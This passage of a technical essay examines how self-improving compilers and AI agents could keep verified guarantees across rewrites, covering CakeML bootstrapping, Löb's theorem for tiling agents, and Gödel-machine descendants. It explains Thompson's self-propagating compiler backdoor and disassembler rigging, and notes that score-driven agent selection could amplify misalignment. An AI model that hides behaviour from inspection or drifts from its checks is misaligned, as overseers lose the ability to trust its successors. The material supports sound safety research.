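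According to that theorem, the machine code produces the output that the compile function would produce in the logic, unless it runs out of memory. This exception exists because CakeML's semantics sets no limit on the size of lists or numbers, while a real machine has finite memory. In a chain of self-compilations, any version might therefore run out of memory before it finishes writing its successor. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, calls this an "irritating get-out clause" and describes a newer semantics that lets developers prove memory limits for particular programs.

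### One round and many rounds

Tan and colleagues used the compiler's correctness theorem only once. They did not prove what happens when someone runs the new executable and then runs its output. Such a proof would have to cover how other tools turn that output into an executable and load it into memory. They thought there was little to gain from attempting this without a formal account of linking and loading.

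The developers had discussed this earlier on their mailing list. In *Iterated bootstrap theorem?*, Yong Kiam Tan (2017) asked whether they could prove a theorem about k rounds of self-compilation, one inside the logic and k − 1 outside. He thought they probably could, but that the theorem would have "some weird nested assumptions" about each run. Myreen (2017) replied that for two rounds, the theorem would state that running one external program produces another with the same behaviour as the verified compiler.

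The nested guarantee would be roughly as follows. If the first program is loaded correctly and has enough memory, it outputs a second program. If the second program is also loaded correctly and has enough memory, it behaves like compile. Each further round adds another such condition. The developers' interest was practical, because Tan hoped to run a simple, fast compiler inside the logic and leave the slow optimisations to the round outside.

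So the induction is easy on paper, but CakeML's machine-checked theorem about the standalone compiler covers only one round of self-compilation. A self-modifying agent would face the same gap each time it stores its successor as a file and starts it, because a proof about either version need not cover those steps.

A test can cover part of the gap. In *Bootstrapping a verified compiler for an imperative language in Rocq*, Korban (2025) bootstrapped a small compiler in the same general way. He then used the resulting assembly program to compile the compiler's source again and checked that the output was identical to that program. A difference would have pointed to an error outside the proof.

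### Thompson's backdoor

Identical output does not rule out a deliberate attack. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, published in 1984. He asked how far to trust a claim that a program contains no Trojan horses, or hidden malicious code.

The attacker starts with a clean compiler and adds two rules to its source. The first inserts a backdoor when the compiler recognises the program that checks passwords at login. The second inserts both rules when the compiler recognises its own clean source. The attacker compiles this altered source once, installs the executable and restores the clean source. Whenever anyone then compiles the clean source with the installed compiler, the new executable contains both rules.

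The second rule works only if the inserted code includes a copy of itself. The code can do this without being endlessly long by using one piece of text both as instructions and as data. This sentence works the same way: write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks, "write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks". Lecture notes from NYU give a one-line program that prints itself by applying a function to a quoted copy of that function.

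A compiler with clean source c can have an honest executable m and a backdoored executable b. Each executable reproduces itself when it compiles c, so both pass the test of recompiling and comparing. Neither reading c nor proving it correct reveals the backdoor, because the proof is valid but b is not a refinement of c. The induction therefore fails at its starting point, and every later version inherits the backdoor.

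Thompson carried out this attack inside his organisation, according to a set of notes titled *Trusting Trust*. Colleagues noticed because a mistake in how the backdoor handled a piece of text made the compiler's executable grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Comparing successive versions exposed the attack only because the backdoor failed to copy itself exactly. Thompson gave the original code to Russ Cox in 2023, and *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) shows it running.

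Inspecting the machine code could reveal the backdoor, but the inspector needs a tool to display that code, and the attacker can alter the tool too. Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) recounts a version of the attack in which the compiler rigged the disassembler, so the victim saw nothing wrong.

### Two ways to counter it

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) uses a second compiler, t, to check a suspect compiler executable. In the simplest case, that executable is supposed to be the result of the compiler compiling its own source, c.

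1. Compile c with t. The result, x, will usually differ from the suspect executable because t generates different machine code. But if t compiles c correctly, x behaves as c does.
2. Compile c with x. The result should be the file that an honest compiler produces from its own source.
3. Compare this file with the suspect executable, bit for bit.

If the suspect executable is b, the files will differ, because x never contained the two rules. The second compiler may have bugs or even backdoors, as long as they don't affect this compilation. The compiler under test must also produce the same file every time it compiles the same source, or untampered executables would fail the comparison.

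An earlier version of the method required a compiler that had compiled itself. Wheeler's dissertation removes this restriction and includes a formal proof, and his defence slides list demonstrations on the C compilers TinyCC and GCC and on a Lisp compiler. Under the proof's assumptions, a match shows that the executable corresponds to its source. The files will still match if the source contains a bug or an openly written backdoor. A match combined with a proof that the source is correct would give the induction its starting point.

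CakeML's bootstrap removes the suspect compiler instead of testing it. Kumar points out that an attacker would have to corrupt the theorem prover to recognise the compiler during evaluation or to substitute malicious machine code when exporting the result. Another prover could check the proof independently, though in 2015 the proofs were too large for this to be practical. The proof that `compile` is correct also rules out bugs in the compiler's source code, which Wheeler's comparison does not.

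Ordinary compilers still had a small role in the 2014 system. Its developers started the verified machine code from a C program of about 30 lines, which they compiled with standard tools. A backdoored C compiler could in principle have attacked CakeML at that step. Thompson had warned that assemblers, loaders and microcode could carry the same kind of backdoor, and that it would be harder to detect at lower levels (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). The CakeML project has since extended its theorems to a small processor called Silver, down to its design in the hardware language Verilog. Users must still trust the tools and factories that turn the design into a chip.

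A self-modifying agent may need to inspect more than its own source. If the build process adds something that the source doesn't contain, the agent can prove every successor's source correct and still pass the addition on.

### Changing a program while it runs

A compiler can also work inside a running program. The 2014 CakeML system is a *read-eval-print loop*, which reads a line of code, compiles it, adds the machine code to memory, runs it, prints the result and waits for the next line. If a user enters "val x = 3;" and later "x + 1;", the compiler needs the location where the first line stored x in order to compile the second.

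The proof therefore uses an *invariant*, a condition that must hold at the start of every round. It requires three things to agree: the values that the semantics assigns to names, the compiler's record of where those values are, and the contents of memory. The developers proved that if these agree before a line runs, they also agree when it finishes. If a line fails partway through, the names it introduced must not remain defined, so the compiler prepares one record for success and another for failure, and the loop keeps the one that applies.

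Unlike the theorem about the standalone compiler, this one covers any number of rounds, because the verified program loads and starts the new code itself. But the compiler runs in a separate session whose code stays the same while the user's program grows, so the compiler doesn't replace itself.

Myreen considers this repeated compilation perhaps the hardest part of the first version. The team borrowed proof methods from an earlier verified just-in-time compiler. The processor model also had to cover code that changes as it runs. For example, a real processor may keep an old copy of an instruction in its cache after the program overwrites that instruction in memory. The next version of CakeML returned to compiling whole programs in advance.

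Just-in-time compilers often also have to recover from wrong guesses. They may produce fast code that assumes a variable always holds a small number, and return to slower, general code if the assumption fails. The general code has to continue from the middle of the calculation, so the compiler must reconstruct the state that this code would have reached on its own.

*Dynamic software updating*, which replaces a program's code while it runs, has the same problem on a larger scale. The new version may be correct when it starts from its own initial state, but an update starts it from a state that the old version created. The update therefore needs a *state transformer*, a function that converts the old version's data into the form the new version uses.

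Suppose the file-opening agent switches to its caching version while running. A correct transformer keeps the list of permitted files, sets both version numbers to 0 and starts with an empty cache. An incorrect one might fill the cache with "yes" and "no" answers from a log to save time. If the owner has revoked permission for a file since the agent last opened it, the cache will contain an outdated "yes" with a current version number, and the agent will break the revocation rule. The error is only in the transformer, since both programs are correct on their own.

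It is also easier to update between requests than halfway through a top-to-bottom search, when the old program is at a position on the list that may have no equivalent in the new lookup method. In a simulation proof, the transformer must turn every old state in which an update can happen into a matching new state. The simulation then guarantees that the rest of the run is one the old program could have produced.

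### Chlipala's challenge

Existing verified compilers have done little to improve themselves. CompCert compiles C but is written mainly in the language of the Rocq proof assistant, so it cannot compile itself. Chlipala notes that his own project, Fiat Cryptography, is similarly limited because it compiles only a small part of the language it is written in. CakeML can compile itself, but it doesn't search widely for better code.

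His 2026 challenge is to build a verified compiler that compiles itself and searches for better programs using parallel computation on the scale of deep learning. Its proofs should cover correctness and any other requirements that turn out to matter, including those about leaks through choices that are left open.

Chlipala gives several reasons for thinking the problem is instructive. Compilers have helped to improve themselves for decades, and researchers know how to define a safe one. Thompson's attack shows that even a compiler can pass hidden behaviour to its successors, which resembles what AI safety researchers fear from more capable systems. Experiments also carry little risk of harm outside the laboratory. Finally, the work could be profitable, because better compilers would let AI companies run the same models on less hardware.

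Parts of the challenge look more feasible than a few years ago because coding agents can now produce compiler proofs in days or weeks, as in the projects of Paraskevopoulou and of Wang and colleagues. But in both projects, separate agents worked on the compiler rather than the compiler rewriting itself.

Large parallel searches would complicate defenses against Thompson's attack. If the output depends on which of a thousand processors finishes first, two runs of an untampered compiler may produce different files, and Wheeler's comparison no longer works. Developers could address this by recording the choices made in one run and repeating them in the next. Running the whole search inside a theorem prover would be far too slow, but CakeML's treatment of register allocation suggests searching outside the prover and checking only the result inside it.

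Self-compilation alone brings only a limited improvement. Suppose a compiler's optimisations halve the running time of every program, and an unoptimised build of the compiler takes 100 seconds to compile its own source. The executable it produces does the same job in 50 seconds. When that executable compiles the source, it produces an identical copy of itself, which also takes 50 seconds. Self-compilation has made the compiler faster but hasn't improved the programs it produces.

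The result can be different if the compiler searches under a time limit. With an hour to search, a version that runs twice as fast can examine about twice as many candidates. It may then find a better program for its own source, which makes the next version faster still. The correctness theorem allows this if it requires only that the output refine the input. It doesn't guarantee progress, so developers would have to measure each version's speed or prove a separate theorem about speed.

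Throughout this process, the semantics of both languages, the correctness theorem and the trusted base stay fixed. The compiler can become faster, use less memory and choose better among correct outputs. This choice among correct outputs could matter more for an agent than for a compiler. For example, a chess program that has one minute per move will find different moves once it runs faster. If its specification requires only legal moves, every version satisfies it, and a proof of correctness doesn't limit which legal moves the program chooses.

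## Can an agent trust the proofs its successor will find?

A compiler that compiles itself doesn't have to judge the result, because its developers have already proved the new source correct. A self-modifying agent leaves that work to its successor, which will have to work out which actions are safe in situations the agent never considered. If the successor does this by finding proofs, the agent has to decide whether to trust proofs that nobody has written yet. The natural choice is a successor that uses the same axioms and rules of proof as the agent, but the agent cannot justify trusting even that successor in the obvious way.

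### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. T must include enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, which it can do by encoding each proof as a number. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. T ⊢ φ means that T proves the statement φ. The formula □φ expresses, in T's language, that a T-proof of φ exists.

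A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. People who rely on T assume that it is sound, so one might expect T to prove □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ") for every φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can do this only where it already proves φ:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

The derivation uses three facts about proofs:

- **Necessitation:** if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- **Distribution:** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
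- **Repetition:** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

It also needs a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Gödel showed how to construct such sentences, using much the same trick that lets Thompson's backdoor contain a copy of itself. T then proves each of these lines:

```
1   L → (□L → φ)         meaning of L
2   □(L → (□L → φ))      necessitation, from 1
3   □L → □(□L → φ)       distribution, from 2
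4   □L → (□□L → □φ)      distribution, from 3
5   □L → □□L             repetition
6   □L → □φ              from 4 and 5
7   □φ → φ               the assumption
8   □L → φ               from 6 and 7
9   L                    meaning of L, from 8
10  □L                   necessitation, from 9
11  φ                    from 8 and 10
```

If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, line 7 amounts to the statement that T is consistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

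The derivation works not only when □ means "provable" but for any notion of knowledge or belief that obeys the same three rules and allows sentences like L. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once such sentences are added. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

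### The obstacle for an agent that acts on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification in 2013. Suppose the file-opening agent is considering a successor. The successor performs a requested action a whenever it finds a proof in T of Safe(a), the statement that a doesn't break the revocation rule. The agent also reasons in T, and it approves a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe.

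1. From the successor's code, the agent proves that the successor acts only on proofs: T ⊢ Does(a) → □Safe(a).
2. To approve the successor, it needs T ⊢ Does(a) → Safe(a).
3. The missing link is T ⊢ □Safe(a) → Safe(a), for every action a.
4. By Löb's theorem, T ⊢ Safe(a) for every action a.

One such action is opening a file just after the owner has revoked permission. T would prove that this is safe, but it also proves from the rule that it isn't, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, the agent can never prove the missing step and has to reject the successor.

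The agent would have to reject an exact copy of itself for the same reason. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) traces the problem to the agent's current reasoning, which the agent can't affirm is sound even before it modifies anything.

The agent could do without the missing link if it could predict everything its successor will do, but such a successor would hardly be an improvement on the agent. Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, includes this problem under *Vingean reflection*, the study of how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself. The agent may prove general facts about the successor, such as that its motors move only after a checker has accepted a proof, but not which proofs it will find. Researchers are looking for a way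 to do this reasoning without "collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism", as *The Self-Improvement Problem* puts it.

Löb's theorem still matters for real agents, which can search only for proofs up to some length k. For one fixed k, an agent could in principle examine every proof up to that length, though there would be far too many. A bounded version of Löb's theorem obstructs a general argument that covers all large k. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies that version to a program that cooperates with an opponent if it finds a proof, of length at most k, that the opponent will cooperate. Two copies of the program cooperate once k is large enough, so the self-fulfilling effect of Löb's theorem persists when proof length is limited.

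### Why compiler proofs avoid the obstacle

A verified compiler has a theorem guaranteeing that whenever it turns a program S into compiled code C, S ≈ C. In *Verified compilation*, Yallop (2025) states the various forms of this guarantee in terms of observable behaviour, and none of them depends on what anyone can prove. When a compiler compiles its own source, its developers apply the same theorem to one more program, without ever needing the principle that whatever T proves is true.

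Compilers that check certificates also avoid the obstacle, as long as the certificates are limited enough. Axon's certificates cover only specific kinds of claim about two programs, and Lean can prove that Axon's checker accepts only correct ones. Suppose a compiler accepted *any* Lean proof of S ≈ C as a certificate. Proving this compiler correct in Lean would require proving, for every pair of programs, that if Lean proves S ≈ C, then S ≈ C. By Löb's theorem, Lean would then prove that all programs are equivalent.

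Solidus comes close to this design because it accepts optimisations from strangers who supply a proof. But the proof is checked before the optimisation becomes part of the compiler, so the compiler's own theorem doesn't have to cover proofs submitted later.

### Changing the proof system

An agent can avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem by approving only successors that use a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom that everything Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that acts on T₂-proofs. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, but the T₀ agent can't approve a successor this way. Starting with a higher system only delays the end. Logicians can extend the sequence of systems to infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain of successors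 still ends.

Each step down also reduces what can be proved. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree that keeps growing new ones. PA can prove for each starting height separately that the player will eventually win, but it can't prove this for all heights at once. T₁ can, because it has the axiom that PA's separate proofs are all correct.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a way to continue the line forever, using an endless series of systems U₀, U₁, U₂, and so on. Each has an axiom that the next one's proofs are correct. Without a restriction this is inconsistent, because U₀ could turn each of its own proofs into a U₁-proof by raising every index by 1, and so prove its own soundness. They therefore made the axiom in Uₙ apply only if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard set theory. Anyone can check this condition for a particular n, and it always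 holds if ZF is consistent. But U₀ proves that it fails for some n, and so proves ZF inconsistent. The agent would almost certainly be reasoning from a falsehood. Weaver calls such constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor".

Their paper also presents *parametric polymorphism*, a construction by Benya Fallenstein that lets every generation use the same system. It adds a symbol κ for some whole number, without saying which, and this axiom:

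if κ > 0 and the system proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ

Suppose the successor proves that an action is safe for the next κ steps. The agent may conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps, provided κ is positive. This is enough for a conditional approval. The axioms are true in ordinary arithmetic whatever whole number κ stands for, so an outside observer can make κ as large as they like. But the agent can never prove that κ is positive, and it is unclear what κ would mean to an agent making a decision.

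Such results also depend on the environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) shows that certain proof-based agents can *tile*, meaning they can approve successors similar to themselves, if the causal links between events have a particular structure.

The logician Dan Willard took the opposite approach and weakened arithmetic until a system could prove its own consistency. His systems can't prove that multiplying two numbers always gives a result, which severely handicaps an agent that has to reason about programs. The agent also needs more than consistency. If PA is consistent, then so is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". In the same way, a consistent system could prove that a harmful action is safe, as long as it never proves that the action is unsafe.

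### Handing down a rule

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the problem to a program X that is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program in every line of successors that begins with X. The paper keeps the model simple by letting X look up whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves any given statement.

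One possible rule is to accept Y if PA proves that Y is a winner. If PA is sound, a program that says yes to chocolate and follows this rule is a winner, but it rejects a copy of itself because of the obstacle.

Löb's theorem can also help a program. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of FairBot, a program that plays a game where two programs read each other's code and choose whether to cooperate. FairBot cooperates if it finds a PA-proof that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, and PA can prove this from their code. That is the premise of Löb's theorem, so PA proves that both cooperate, and they do.

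The same trick fails badly for successors. Suppose X accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X accepts a copy of itself, because the statement is then trivial. But if PA proves the statement for any Y, X accepts Y, and any program that a winner accepts is a winner by definition. So the statement is true if it is provable, whatever Y is. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves it for every Y, so X accepts every program, including those that refuse chocolate.

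A better rule compares how many steps programs take to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts its own copy. It also accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. The argument continues in the same way, assuming at each step that PA is sound.

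Another rule, from the comments under the post, resembles refinement. Under this rule, X accepts Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. A program following this rule can also accept its own copy, but it can never come to approve a program that the original would have rejected.

Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) suggests proving that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly. We can make this precise by calling a program *careful* if it says yes to chocolate and accepts a program Y only when PA proves that Y is careful. Gödel's method allows this self-referential definition. Suppose X says yes to chocolate and accepts exactly the programs that PA proves careful. PA can prove from X's code that X is careful, without using □φ → φ, so X accepts a copy of itself. PA also proves that any program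 that refuses chocolate is not careful, so X rejects such programs as long as PA is consistent.

### Fixing the proof system at the start

Chlipala responded to the obstacle in a comment on his post about self-improving compilers. He proposed choosing one formal system at the start and keeping it forever. Each new version would come with a proof in that system, or at least a proof that such a proof exists, so nobody would need to develop a new system or prove it consistent.

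For a compiler this works, because every version has to satisfy the same theorem about behaviour. For an agent that acts on proofs, it helps to separate two claims:

- Every action comes with a T-proof that it is safe.
- Every action is safe.

Suppose the agent can act only through a small checker that can't be altered and that carries out an action only if it comes with a valid T-proof of safety. T can prove from the checker's code that every action carried out comes with such a proof. Like a compiler theorem, this claim is about what a program does, and it remains true however many times the agent rewrites everything else.

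We can conclude that every action is *safe* only if we assume that T is sound, at least in what it proves about safety. T can't prove this itself, so someone has to believe it on other grounds. This is a modest assumption by the standards of verified software, since everyone who relies on a Rocq or Lean proof makes a similar one. If every successor uses the same proof system, the trusted base includes this assumption once, instead of gaining a new one with each successor. The program that implements the system also has to be correct, and *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* leaves for later posts the question of how to keep the theorem prover from becoming "a source of dangerous bugs".

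Chlipala's alternative, a proof that a proof exists, is riskier. Let T be PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". An inconsistent system proves everything, so T proves that there is a proof of any statement. Let Z be a program that refuses chocolate. Let Y be a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts only Z. T falsely proves that there is a proof that Z is careful. It follows in T that Y is careful, so a program X that uses T accepts Y, and Y accepts Z. If Y had needed an actual proof that Z is careful, it would have found none, because T is consistent. If PA is sound, it never proves that a nonexistent proof exists, but T can't rule out that T does.

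An agent can protect itself by demanding and checking each proof. Weaver similarly proposes letting the successor think but not act, so that the agent has to approve only one judgement at a time, not every judgement the successor might make. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. Li and colleagues' runtime for proof-writing agents applies such a restriction by keeping Lean outside the editable workspace.

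A fixed system also has a drawback, because an agent that starts with PA can never act on a proof that needs T₁, even if it later finds good reasons to trust PA. This probably matters little for reasoning about software, since the CompCert and CakeML teams each worked for years inside one proof assistant without needing a stronger logic. It would matter more for an agent whose safety proofs depended on new mathematics.

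### Proof checkers that people have verified

A type checker tests whether a program obeys certain rules, and a powerful one, such as the checker for the language F*, can check almost any theorem about code. A checker's approval of itself is worthless as evidence, because, as ezyang (2011) observes, anyone could write a trivial type checker that always reports that it is correct. The developers of F* therefore first proved their checker correct in Coq, and only then used it to check a specification of itself.

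Milawa's chain of checkers avoids Löb's theorem because each checker only has to prove that the next one accepts no new formulas. This claim compares two sets of formulas without asserting that the formulas are true, so it doesn't have the form □φ → φ. Every later checker therefore inherits any unsoundness in the first. The evidence that Milawa proves only true formulas comes from a proof outside Milawa, in the theorem prover HOL4.

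In his thesis, Kumar proved the consistency of a more powerful logic, higher-order logic (HOL), as implemented by the kernel of the HOL Light theorem prover, including the rules by which users add new definitions. The main step was to prove soundness, meaning that each rule of inference derives only true statements from true statements. He then verified a program that implements the kernel and described how to compile it with CakeML's method, so that the guarantee would also cover the machine code.

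All these proofs are themselves in HOL. This is consistent with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem because Kumar defined truth in HOL using a set theory whose axioms he had to assume. HOL can't prove outright that a strong enough set theory has a model, since it would then prove its own consistency. Kumar acknowledges "a risk of infinite regress" and says that a line must be drawn somewhere. His work makes errors in the kernel's code or its rules much less likely, but the reader still has to accept a logic at least as strong as the one being checked.

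In their 2015 work on reflection in HOL, Fallenstein and Kumar make such an assumption explicit. They implemented the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4 by assuming that a *large cardinal* exists, an infinite set so big that standard set theory can't prove there is one. They use this set to build a model of HOL inside HOL. Anything provable is true in the model, and they ensure that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. This is one step of the descending ladder, with the stronger system proving that the weaker one is right. To handle systems that replace themselves, they assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and use a technique related to parametric polymorphism.

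### Confidence without proof

An agent might settle for being nearly certain. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If P(φ) is the probability of φ, their principle is

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The system can represent its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly, and this imprecision is enough to avoid the paradox. The result shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. It also doesn't by itself determine which successors an agent should approve.

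More recent work is about whether an agent that maximises expected utility would want to modify itself at all. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* treats self-trust as the limiting factor in avoiding harmful self-modifications. An agent that expects its future self to choose well has no reason to restrict that self's choices.

The theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport concerns an agent that picks the best action for each possible observation, judging all of them by the beliefs it started with. As *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of anonymous notes, restates it, for every observation o and every self-modifying action m,

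E[u | the agent does m at o] ≤ the highest E[u | the agent does a at o] over ordinary actions a

where E[u | …] is the expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it may be indifferent. Among other things, the theorem assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent would have no need to trust proofs that its successor has yet to find, so this assumption removes much of the original difficulty.

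The notes propose a weaker assumption, that the agent expects its future choice to fall short of the best one by at most ε. Self-modification can then look better than the alternatives by at most ε. Under further assumptions about how the agent learns, the average of these errors tends to zero over time. Occasional large errors are still possible, however, and one may be enough for the agent to make a change it can't undo.

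According to Demski's *understanding trust project update*, the original paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are known and certain. A later paper, *Communication & Trust*, instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to a program on a real computer, which can damage its own code through an ordinary bug. Demski still sees "fundamental unknowns" in how one agent can trust another, according to a description of his research for MATS's *Abram Demski* page.

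## What guarantees remain when a rewrite cannot be proved safe?

The agents in the previous section need a proof before they approve a successor. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its practical descendants instead run tests, which give weaker guarantees.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One part deals with the world by any ordinary method, such as reinforcement learning. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it would be worthwhile. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known about the environment, the resources each operation uses, and a utility function u, such as the expected sum of future rewards.

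One bit of memory, the *switchbit*, controls the change. It starts at 0, and the searcher has to prove a *target theorem* of this form:

u(state at time t with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t with switchbit = 0)

The time t is set slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If t has not yet passed, the machine sets the bit to 1, waits until t has passed, and hands control to the new program, which may overwrite everything except what the hardware reserves. The machine evaluates every rewrite with its current utility function, even a rewrite that would replace that function.

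If the bit stays at 0, the machine carries on as before and keeps searching for better rewrites. The target theorem therefore compares switching now with everything the searcher might find later, and it is false if waiting is worth more. Schmidhuber calls such a change *globally optimal*, but it is optimal only relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial search method. His optimality theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, so if they misdescribe the environment, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

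Some target theorems would be easy to prove. Doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher would almost certainly save more time than installing it takes, and the machine only has to prove which utility is higher, not calculate either one. But it cannot adopt an improvement if its axioms are too weak to prove the benefit, or if the proof needs more time or memory than it has. Löb's theorem adds another difficulty when the new program will act on its own proofs.

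### From proofs to benchmarks

Such proofs are not feasible for most useful changes to present-day AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent built on a language model. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on the task and how the model was trained. Probability theory can describe that uncertainty, but nobody has a model of the system accurate enough to prove anything useful.

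The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests each change. It starts with one coding agent, built around a language model that stays fixed, and keeps an archive of that agent's descendants. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system tests each child on 10 programming tasks, and promising children on up to 200. Any child that can still run and edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

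Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have eliminated this lineage. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system that reached 78.3% on a 60-task version of the benchmark, although that system used a different language model.

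A high score is a poor guide to which agent will have the best descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well the selection scores of two earlier systems correlated with later progress and found correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. Their own system rates an agent by the share of tests passed by its *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose each agent takes 10 tests. Agent A passes 6 and its two children pass 2 and 1, while agent B passes 4 and its children pass 6 and 8. A has a better score than B, but B's clade has passed 60% of its tests and A's only 30%, so the system is more likely to build on B. This estimate correlated with later progress at 0.63 or more.

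The paper also proves that exact knowledge of a clade's prospects would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. This result assumes that proofs use no resources, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions, and that only the final agent matters. Schmidhuber's machine, by contrast, had a single life, spent part of it searching for proofs, and collected rewards throughout.

Neither system guarantees that a change is an improvement, let alone that it is safe. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, selecting agents by their scores on it "could amplify misalignment over successive generations". They ran their agents in isolated environments, and the agents could not change the rules for choosing parent agents and maintaining the archive.

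### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

A checker is *sound* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it accepts all of them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no checker that always gives an answer can be both, even for a very simple measure of quality. Under this measure, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise, including when it runs forever.

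Let p be a program that outputs 0, and let V be any checker that always stops. The proof builds a candidate q that contains its own code, by the same kind of trick as Thompson's backdoor, and uses it to run the checker on itself:

```
q:  if V(p, q) = accept then output 0
    else output 1
```

If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

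A weaker requirement is a searcher that reads the code of the proposal generator and returns one improvement if there is any. This also fails. Suppose the generator proposes a program q, followed by endless copies of p, and q outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If it picks anything else, or nothing, then q outputs 1 and the searcher has missed the only improvement.

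Randomness doesn't help either. If a checker flipped coins and gave the wrong answer at most a third of the time, a deterministic program could try every possible sequence of flips, calculate the probability that the checker accepts, and accept if it was at least half. That program would be sound and complete, which is impossible. Hiding the checker's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a checker that consults a person, though people make mistakes too.

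Time limits restore the guarantee in a weaker form. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the searcher considers a fixed number of proposals, each generated within a time limit. The searcher can then run every candidate for T steps and return one that improves the score, if any does. The trick with q no longer works because q would have to run the searcher, which takes more than T steps, so q would score 0.

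### Rising scores, falling performance

The restored guarantee covers only the time-limited score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* uses a chain of programs with no self-reference and no adversary to show how far that score can drift from real performance. In the six-task case, a *slow* success is a correct answer that arrives after the time limit.

| Version | Fast successes | Slow successes | Failures | Limited score | True score |
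|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and breaks another. The checker detects only the gain, because the task that breaks was already over the limit. With more tasks, this can continue for any number of rounds, until half the tasks fail. The paper recommends re-evaluating periodically with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

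A compiler's correctness theorem would have stopped this chain at the first update. Making a successful program faster is a valid refinement, since CompCert's traces leave out running time, but a compiler may not replace a program that always outputs 1 on a task with one that outputs 0.

### What refusal costs

Verified compilers aren't guaranteed to accept every correct optimisation, so the impossibility theorem doesn't refute them. Axon sometimes discards correct optimisations, and an agent can be equally strict by requiring a proof with each rewrite, as in proof-carrying code. A checker with a sound proof system receives no valid proof for q and rejects it, which misses an improvement but lets no bad rewrite through.

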